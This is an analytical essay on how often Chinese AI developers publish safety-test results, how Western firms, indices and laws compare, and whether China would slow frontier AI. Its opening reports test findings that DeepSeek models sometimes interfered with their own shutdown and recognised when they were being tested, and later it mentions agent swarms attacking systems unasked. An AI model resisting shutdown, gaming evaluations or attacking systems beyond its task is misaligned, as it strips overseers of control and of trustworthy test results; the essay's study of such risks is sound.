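Fangcun's 34 evaluations examined whether the model would exceed a user's instructions, escape human oversight or influence people improperly. The model improved on earlier V4 systems, including in situations involving blackmail. Both groups found that DeepSeek models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. The model that Fangcun tested did so in 39% of tests after a shutdown warning, but in 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

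The 39% is close to the 40% that Concordia AI found without the service's filters, but the tests were different, so the similarity is a coincidence. Both groups' rates varied greatly with the conditions. A developer that wanted to look good could publish Fangcun's 2% and a critic could quote the 39%, and both would be real results for the same model. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, a release would have qualified if DeepSeek had published only the 2%.

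Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that over a few recent months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A good score from such a model is weaker evidence than it used to be, whether an outsider or the developer ran the test.

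### A common yardstick, and what disclosure can measure

Tests by different groups are hard to compare because each group picks its own models, questions and settings. The index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December applies one method to 56 models. Its score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones.

The Artificial Analysis index deliberately covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse, self-harm, and chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideology, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, which depends heavily on context. Most of the questions required by the Chinese standard cover the kinds of subjects this index omits. A model could therefore pass every test for a Chinese filing and do badly on the index, or the reverse, without either result being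 wrong.

Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters and tests closed models through their developers' services. Like CAISI's work, this approximates the access a determined user could get. The results therefore exclude the filters that a Chinese company with open weights uses on its own service, but include those of a closed competitor.

The outside tests make it hard to judge a model's safety by whether its developer published results. GLM-5.2's developer published no results on safeguards, and outside testing found the model strong in one respect and weak in another. The 15 models CAICT rated ranged from controllable to high risk, though all came from companies that publish results for only a minority of their releases. Publishing a result does not make a model safe either. MiniMax and DeepSeek deserve credit for disclosing the dangers they found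 in M4 and R1, but that alone is no reason for a customer to prefer these models.

Companies that publish safety-test results might still make safer models on average, since a company that expects to publish has more reason to fix the problems it finds. Researchers could check this by comparing outside scores for models with published results against scores for similar models without them. The Artificial Analysis index would be a good place to start because it uses the same tests for every model. But only 31 releases qualify, and many are now old or obscure, so the index may include too few of them for a useful comparison until more Chinese developers publish.

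## How Western AI companies compare

SemiAnalysis found published safety-test results for 3.6% of the releases it counted from nine Chinese companies. It counted no Western releases, so its data don't show what the share would be for American and European companies under the same rule.

SemiAnalysis did not calculate a rate for all releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ПРАЙМ gives the percentage for Chinese models and then mentions the dangerous-capability tests that these three companies publish, which may lead readers to conclude that the American rate is close to 100%. Those tests cover the companies' flagships.

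SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had published a full set of safety-test results for a frontier model. This is a fairer comparison with Western companies because it is limited to flagship models on both sides.

### What a fair comparison would need

A Western count would have to treat dated snapshots the same way, because American companies release them too. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and offered programmers two more dated versions that August and November. SemiAnalysis would count these as three releases if it used the method it applied to Qwen, but OpenAI published only one system card for GPT-4o. The card came out 87 days after the launch, more than twice the median Chinese delay of 42 days.

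The Chinese count goes back to 2021, so comparing it with Western releases from 2026 would also mix differences between countries with changes over time. Western companies also published little about the safety of individual language models in 2021. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 dates from March 2023.

The same inclusion rule also has to apply to Western and Chinese models. A Western release should count if its developer published even a one-line toxicity score for it, but not just because the developer usually publishes system cards.

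The choice of companies could affect the result more than any of these. SemiAnalysis's list includes StepFun, which few people outside the industry have heard of, so a matching Western list would include Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral as well as the three leaders. It would also need a rule for models that only selected customers can use, even if their system cards are public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that some recent systems were so capable that their developers would not release them without strong restrictions.

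Finally, the researchers would have to treat small and open-weight variants the same way for Chinese and Western companies, either listing them all or grouping them into families.

Checking a random sample of Western releases would be enough for a comparison. If 40 of 100 randomly chosen releases had published safety-test results, the true share would probably lie between 30% and 50%, and even the low end is far above 3.6%.

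### An illustration from Anthropic and Google

Two short lists from 2025 illustrate how the rule works on Western releases. One contains Anthropic's Claude models, and the other contains the general chat models in Google's Gemma 3 line, which have open weights and come in many sizes. The lists do not provide an estimate for either company or for the West.

| Releases in 2025 | Number | With results, strict reading | With results, generous reading |
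|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 in 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B (March) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemma 3n in E2B and E4B (June) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 270M (August) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
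| Total | 14 | 7 | 14 |

All seven Claude models count as launch-time disclosures because Anthropic published a system card (for Opus 4.1, an addendum to one) on the day it released each model. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shared a card that gave figures for both.

The Gemma models are much harder to classify. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that the models rarely broke the company's safety policies and knew little about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it does not give the rates for each model size. The documents for the later models use similarly general wording. A generous reader could call this a substantive finding, while a strict one would group it with claims that lack figures. The combined result for the two lists is 50% or 100%, depending on how the reader classifies these few sentences.

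Google also released seven base versions, one for each Gemma model. They have no results of their own, so including them lowers the range to between 33% and 67%. The list still leaves out compressed versions and specialised ones, such as those for medicine.

Google is one of the three companies that publish dangerous-capability tests, and it does so for Gemini, its main commercial line. It also publishes system cards for its flagship models, but readers can infer little from this about whether a small Gemma model has a published safety score.

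Anthropic and Alibaba each have seven published results. Alibaba's are spread over 238 releases (2.9%), while Anthropic's cover every model on its list. If Anthropic had released another 187 undocumented variants in 2025, its rate would have been 3.6%, though the public would have known just as much about the original seven models. But Anthropic published its seven results in one year, while Alibaba took more than five, and that difference doesn't depend on the number of variants.

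A full Western count would therefore probably be well above 3.6% and well below 100%. The figure would depend mainly on how many small open models the researchers included.

### What American companies publish about their flagships

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document their evaluations in some detail. All three explain how they tried to draw out a model's full ability, for example by testing a version that does not refuse requests and giving the model extra software tools. They also use outside testers and pay people who find security flaws.

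Two of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself and whether it schemes against its developers. Google DeepMind came slightly behind both companies because its model cards give less detail. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and a description of how its models should behave.

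Meta has begun to run more internal and external evaluations, but left out manipulation. xAI, now part of SpaceX, publishes some results on dangerous capabilities. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in them, including no data on whether the models can speed up AI research. A count of which companies publish results would overrate xAI by putting it level with OpenAI.

All five American companies have also published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In June, none of the Chinese companies in the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI) had one, and neither did Mistral. DeepSeek published the summary of its risk policy six months later.

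A published framework is easier to check than an internal one, but the company can still change it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. DeepSeek's policy has a similar weakness because it sets requirements by comparing a new model with those already available.

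The American documents omit important things too. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model in the index. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing a group that uses it with a group that doesn't. A score on a set of biology questions is a much weaker substitute, because a model may answer the questions correctly and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. Companies also rarely disclose how well they protect their weights from theft, and their frameworks seldom give the exact figure that would trigger stronger safeguards.

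American companies used to be less reliable about publishing safety results on time. In 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. xAI published a card for Grok 4 after 42 days, the same as the median delay among the later Chinese disclosures. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, but later posted some safety scores for it on a general page. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, all three would count as later disclosures. Late publication is therefore not unique to Chinese companies, but the American companies were late with particular models, while most Chinese releases have no published safety results.

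### Outside assessors

Developers write their own system cards, and until recently few outsiders could check them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in June that almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. Other companies disclosed little about whether their testers could publish freely.

Testing before a public release can also come too late for a company's own staff, who may already be using the model. OpenAI told the institute that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose anything about this, and it was criticized for what it disclosed. SemiAnalysis's "at or before launch" measure would not detect this, because it is based on the date of public release.

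Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, which had tested DeepSeek-R1 the year before, would have access much like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

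METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic discloses more than almost any other developer, but someone who read only the published report would still have formed too favourable a view. The same could be true of any of the 31 Chinese results, which outsiders have had less opportunity to check.

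In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The assessors are not fully independent, but they have more independence than they would if OpenAI decided whether anything was published. The closest Chinese equivalent is Concordia AI's commissioned report on DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813.

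None of this would necessarily raise a company's score under SemiAnalysis's rule. METR's review covers Anthropic's models in general, so it might not give a result for any single model, and METR is not the developer. A count of documents can miss the disclosures that companies control least.

### Two indices that score both sides

The best available substitute for a matching count of Western companies' results is an index that applies one method to Chinese and Western companies. The Future of Life Institute's index covers 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gave seven independent experts evidence on each company, and each expert graded only the areas they knew, from A to F against fixed standards. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades within each area and averaged the area scores.

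The risk assessment area is closest to the subject of the count. It covers tests a company has run on its current flagship model, including dangerous-capability evaluations, but not promises.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) is broader than the SemiAnalysis count. The Stanford index gave 13 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, a score out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their data, computing power and models, and about how the models are used.

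| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall (0 to 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, risk assessment | Stanford, transparency (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 31 |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | F | Not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 18 |

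The risk-assessment grades support SemiAnalysis's claim about frontier models. Three American companies have a C+, and all three Chinese ones have an F. Z.AI got an F even though it reportedly publishes a safety result every year, and so did Alibaba, which has published seven. A toxicity score does little to raise this grade, which also depends on uplift trials and outside testing.

The grades also vary too much among Western companies for "Western" to be a useful category. Mistral has an F for risk assessment and a lower overall score than any of the three Chinese companies. xAI scores below Z.AI and Alibaba overall. The gap is between three American companies and the rest, except Meta, which falls in between.

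In Stanford's index, DeepSeek is one point ahead of Meta and three behind OpenAI. Most of the index's points are for subjects other than safety. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers on how it builds its models, while OpenAI treats much of that as a trade secret. A company can therefore be open about engineering and say little about its models' risks, or the reverse. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, so Western companies as a group were hardly becoming more open, though the researchers also changed some of the questions and the companies scored.

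The Future of Life Institute's index has a few features that may favour American companies. Its area for information sharing gives credit for taking part in a G7 reporting scheme and for signing the European Union's code of practice, neither of which is an obvious priority for a Chinese company. It also gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral as the four companies that did not answer. All four are among the five companies with the lowest overall scores. Companies could use the survey to supply evidence they had not published, so those that did not answer could have lost points in more than one area.

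The institute tried to limit this bias by explaining Chinese regulation in each area to the reviewers. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute also acknowledged that its reviewers have difficulty telling whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it.

The institute's index omits six of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count, including Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot. Its evidence also predates DeepSeek's policy, Hy4's system card and the findings on M4, so the next edition could give the Chinese companies noticeably better grades without any change in method.

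### What the law requires companies to publish

American companies published safety results mostly by choice until California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and made part of the practice compulsory. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework. It must also publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that escapes its developer's control. These are roughly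 the three subjects on which SemiAnalysis found no public tests for any Chinese frontier model.

A summary with concrete results would count as a launch-time disclosure under SemiAnalysis's rule. The developer may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it has to explain why. The law does not require a report on each small variant, so even a company that fully obeyed it could have a low percentage in a count like SemiAnalysis's.

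New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The biggest difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The Future of Life Institute also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among the state rules in force or due to take effect.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Developers that had a model on the market before the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. The Act requires most developers to publish a summary of their training data, which is not a safety result. If a model could pose risks across society, as those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations are presumed to, its developer must also test it and reduce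 the risks. The developer reports on this mainly to the regulator.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each covered model, and publish shortened versions where the public needs them to judge or reduce the risk. The regulator can therefore learn far more than a customer, as in China. This may help explain why Mistral comes last in the index despite working under some of the world's strictest AI rules.

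None of these laws exempts Chinese companies. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and developers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there. The California and New York laws cover companies based on computing power and revenue, not nationality.

The thresholds exclude many Chinese models. Z.AI's 2025 revenue of $105 million is far below California's $500 million threshold. Tencent is large enough, but its models may have been trained with too little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Hy4 has 49 billion active parameters, so Tencent would have needed about 340 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold and about 34 trillion to reach Europe's. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. If Tencent used a similar amount,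 Hy4 is close to Europe's threshold and at about a tenth of California's, before counting any later training.

The thresholds are based on how much computing a developer used, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. An American company that trains a capable model efficiently could fall outside California's law too. California would also have difficulty enforcing the law against a Chinese developer that had no office or property in the state and had only put its model's weights on a public website.

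American and European laws have probably already increased disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found that the five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as those laws' deadlines approached. Chinese companies had no comparable deadline for publishing dangerous-capability tests, so part of the gap between the two countries' flagship models may be due to the law rather than how much the companies care about safety. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing such tests before any law required it.

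## Whether the count shows that China will not slow AI development

SemiAnalysis used the count to support a larger claim about the Chinese government. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Chinese companies publish few safety-test results.
2. No Chinese rule imposes duties on developers because of how much computing power they used to train a model, or because of what the model can do.
3. Chinese officials seldom discuss the risks of frontier models.
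4. State plans favour the rapid adoption of AI.
5. Therefore, Beijing will not slow the development of frontier AI.

The conclusion could mean that China will not slow down by itself, or that it would refuse to slow down even if the United States did the same and each side could check on the other. The four premises support the first reading much better than the second, because they describe what Chinese companies and officials do now, when nobody has made China such an offer.

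### Amodei's proposal and the Chinese reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, less than four weeks before the SemiAnalysis article. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

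Under the proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic immediately committed to giving such evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

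China had reason to dislike the essay. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" and called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied on 14 September that all parties should work together on AI, and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

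Others rejected a slowdown more directly. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). On 2 December Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Su works for a private firm and Gao only advises the government, so neither statement is official policy. The foreign ministry's official answer leaves more room for an agreement.

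Amodei's own words partly support the Chinese complaint that a slowdown would serve American companies. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could fairly read this as an offer to stay in second place. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

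Amodei could still be right about the danger even if he has a commercial interest in warning about it. The complaint gives China a good reason to reject these particular terms, but it is a much weaker reason to think the Chinese government would reject all terms.

### What publication says about the state

Whether a company publishes safety-test results depends mainly on the law and its customers. Chinese law requires companies to report only to the regulator, so the publication rate would probably be low whatever the government thinks about the pace of frontier development.

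Leading American AI companies have published safety results without slowing down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published dangerous-capability results for years while competing to release stronger models. On 13 September President Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The American government had thus refused to slow down as clearly as China's had, even though the country's leading AI companies publish system cards.

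The Chinese government has also restrained large companies without waiting for them to publish anything. It approved no new video games between July 2021 and April 2022, which cost Tencent and its competitors a lot of money. This shows that officials can stop an industry's new products for months, but not what they want from AI developers, because games matter far less to the state than AI.

### Chinese rules and what triggers them

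SemiAnalysis is right that China has no binding rule triggered by a model's training compute (the computing power used to train it) or capability. China has many binding rules on AI, but they apply based on what a service does or whom it reaches.

Since September 2025, companies in China have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file, whatever the size of the model. Rules on companion chatbots, which imitate a person and may form an emotional bond with the user, deal with dependence and distress. In a December 2025 draft, the internet regulator proposed reminding users to take a break after two hours and requiring a safety assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds are based on the number of users, while California and the European Union base theirs on computing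 power.

A company also needs a parent's consent to process the personal data of a child under 14. Other rules cover AI agents. A developer could obey all these rules and still train a model capable of serious cyberattacks without telling anyone.

Chinese law does have this gap, but it is poor evidence that China will not slow AI development. The American and European laws with compute thresholds do not limit how fast a developer may improve its models. If China copied California's law, SemiAnalysis would have to drop a premise, but the pace of Chinese development might not change.

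Governments can also act before they have a rule. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how the White House responded to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by setting up what was in effect a prior-approval system for frontier models. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.AI, said in June that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. The Chinese government may therefore soon have to make a similar decision, and its current rules give little indication of what it would decide.

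Chinese officials may already be thinking about slowing AI development. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Chinese companies would lose foreign customers under such limits, but could still build new models just as quickly. The motive might also be to keep technology away from competitors.

### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

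On 14 September, the day Guo replied to Amodei, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a long document on AI risks. TMTPost's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released it at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. TC260 worked on it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Earlier versions came out in 2024 and 2025.

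TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks arise from its use, and secondary risks are the wider consequences. The committee suggests technical countermeasures for each class and gives separate advice to model developers, to those who build and run applications, and to users. An appendix on agents takes up 14 pages of the English version, more than three times as many as the appendix on grading risks.

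In the preface, the committee writes that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and that dangers from computer networks are spreading into the physical world. It also writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively and at an accelerating rate, and it calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this will go beyond what people can foresee and control. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control.

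This is very close to the first of Amodei's two worries. The committee published its bilingual document of about 130 pages two days after his essay, too soon to have written it in response. People working under the Chinese regulator had evidently developed a similar concern independently.

They did not propose the same remedy. In its principles, the committee makes promoting innovation and development the first priority, and treats preventing risks as the starting point and purpose of governance. Those principles can support either more caution or faster development.

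The framework is non-binding guidance from a standards committee, and its stated purpose is to build a practical consensus. A company could ignore its advice on loss of control without breaking the law. SemiAnalysis can therefore accept that the framework exists and still claim that China has no capability-based duties.

Guidance from this committee can still gain force later, as its 2024 document on generative AI did when it developed into a national standard. If the regulator began asking for dangerous-capability evaluations in chatbot filings, companies would have to take them seriously even without a new law, but the framework does not commit the regulator to asking for them.

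### How often officials discuss frontier risks

Officials seldom discuss frontier risks, according to a review of 102 Chinese texts. Frontier risks appear in 86% of the texts by technical scientists, 22% of those by legal scholars and 23% of those by officials. Only 13 of the 102 call for binding duties.

The difference between scientists and officials is too large to dismiss, but its meaning depends on how the reviewers chose the texts. If they searched for well-known writing on AI safety, they would have found scientists who already worried about frontier models and missed the many who never write about them. Official documents usually cover many more subjects, so a plan that deals with farms, hospitals and factories may leave out loss of control only because it is about something else. A fairer test would take all the texts on AI safety that each group published in a fixed period, or a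 random sample of them.

The size of each group also matters, because a share of 23% could be 3 of 13 texts or 7 of 30. With 13 texts, the share would be 31% if one more official had mentioned frontier risks.

Coding the texts into categories also requires judgement. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay in September naming six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. A strict coder might count only dangers such as loss of control or biological weapons as frontier risks and exclude a text that dealt only with political stability, while another coder might include it.

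Gao Wen would be hard to classify as well, since he runs a laboratory and advises the state. His remarks in Hong Kong also show that the 86% does not measure support for a slowdown, because a scientist can discuss frontier risks at length and still conclude that development should continue.

A simple percentage gives every text the same weight, although an essay by the minister of state security is probably better evidence of policy than ten articles by junior officials. The 13 calls for binding duties may be the most useful figure in the review. They suggest that even among people who write about AI governance, few were pressing for the kind of law that SemiAnalysis finds missing. But people in China may propose such duties privately, and a review of published texts would miss those proposals.

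### Adoption targets

SemiAnalysis is clearly right that Chinese state plans favour rapid adoption. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

However, adoption differs from frontier development. A hospital that starts using an existing model to write its records adds to adoption without making any model more capable. In principle, China could reach 90% adoption with the models it has now. A government that wants AI in nearly every workplace also has good reason to care whether it is reliable.

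Some Chinese criticism of the AI boom is more about how AI is used than how capable it is. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports an argument by Jiang Yuhao, a scholar writing in a Chinese policy journal, that heavy spending on AI had brought few productivity gains outside the information technology sector, especially in America. Someone who agreed with Jiang might prefer to spend the next billion yuan helping factories use AI rather than training a larger model.

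In practice, developing frontier AI and deploying it widely go together more than this suggests. *China is betting on spreading AI* (Choyleva, 2026) argues that China is showing it can do both. Wide use also brings in revenue that companies can spend on training. The targets are therefore moderate evidence that the government would dislike a slowdown that made AI less useful or more expensive, but weak evidence about a slowdown that affected only the few most powerful models.

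Talk of a race makes it easy to miss this difference. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) complain that people are too preoccupied with who is winning to ask basic questions. One such question is surely what each country is trying to win.

### Evidence from after the article

Chinese institutions had been talking more concretely about catastrophic risks well before the article. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls itself the Chinese counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But the strongest evidence against SemiAnalysis's account of what officials discuss came out in the weeks after 8 October, so the firm could not have considered it.

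On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to 凤凰网. These measures could eventually fill the gap that SemiAnalysis identified. But the State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then left it out in 2025, so the promise of faster legislation deserves some scepticism. Even if the safety standards are introduced, they would not necessarily slow AI development.

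An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in mid-November. It described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves very rapidly and could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan, quoted in jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), said that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language on existential risk.

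The essay is good evidence that the subject is acceptable at a high level of the Party, but much weaker evidence of a change in policy. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view, but it does not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs points out. The same post reports that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Two of the nine companies in the count are therefore openly interested in recursive self-improvement, which worries both Amodei and TC260.

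The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. On 26 September they agreed to set up a formal dialogue, with the next session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, had urged them to use the September talks to discuss a slowdown. Xi Jinping and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

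China's own short record of the Shenzhen meeting adds little detail. None of the reported outcomes limits how fast either country develops AI. But the talks show that the Chinese government will discuss AI risks with the United States at the highest level, even while it faces restrictions on chips. That makes it harder to claim with certainty what China would refuse.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

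Suppose one government wants to develop frontier AI as fast as possible whatever anyone else does. A second would prefer every country to slow down, but thinks slowing down alone would be the worst outcome. As long as nobody offers a credible agreement to slow down, both governments encourage their companies, promote adoption and reject foreign demands to hold back. SemiAnalysis's four premises fit either government about equally well, so they cannot show which of the two describes China's.

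According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic itself had said that a slowdown would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The think tank calls this an extremely complex form of arms control. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also concluded that Anthropic's proposal would be viable only with both the United States and China.

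China's answer would probably also depend on the kind of limit. Suppose that Chinese models are six months behind American ones. If both countries agreed to a ceiling at the level of today's best American model, Chinese developers could catch up by continuing for six months. If both countries instead halved their rate of progress, Chinese developers would need a year to reach that level, and American developers would still be ahead. A government could therefore accept the first agreement and reject the second while holding the same view of the risks.

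The count is relevant to a possible agreement mainly because of verification. A country that agreed to slow down would want to know what the other country's companies were training and what their models could do. SemiAnalysis's figures are good evidence that Chinese companies have had little practice at telling outsiders such things. Published test results would not be enough to verify a slowdown anyway, because a company could report honestly on the models it released and say nothing about a stronger one it was still training. Inspectors would need access to the companies or a way to measure the computing power they use.

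The count is consistent with weak legal pressure on Chinese companies to publish test results, and the lack of any legal duty based on a model's capabilities helps explain it. Together with the adoption targets and the response to Amodei, the count makes a slowdown by China alone look unlikely. To find out whether the Chinese government would accept a mutual slowdown, the United States would have to propose terms that China could verify, and say what would happen to the chip restrictions.
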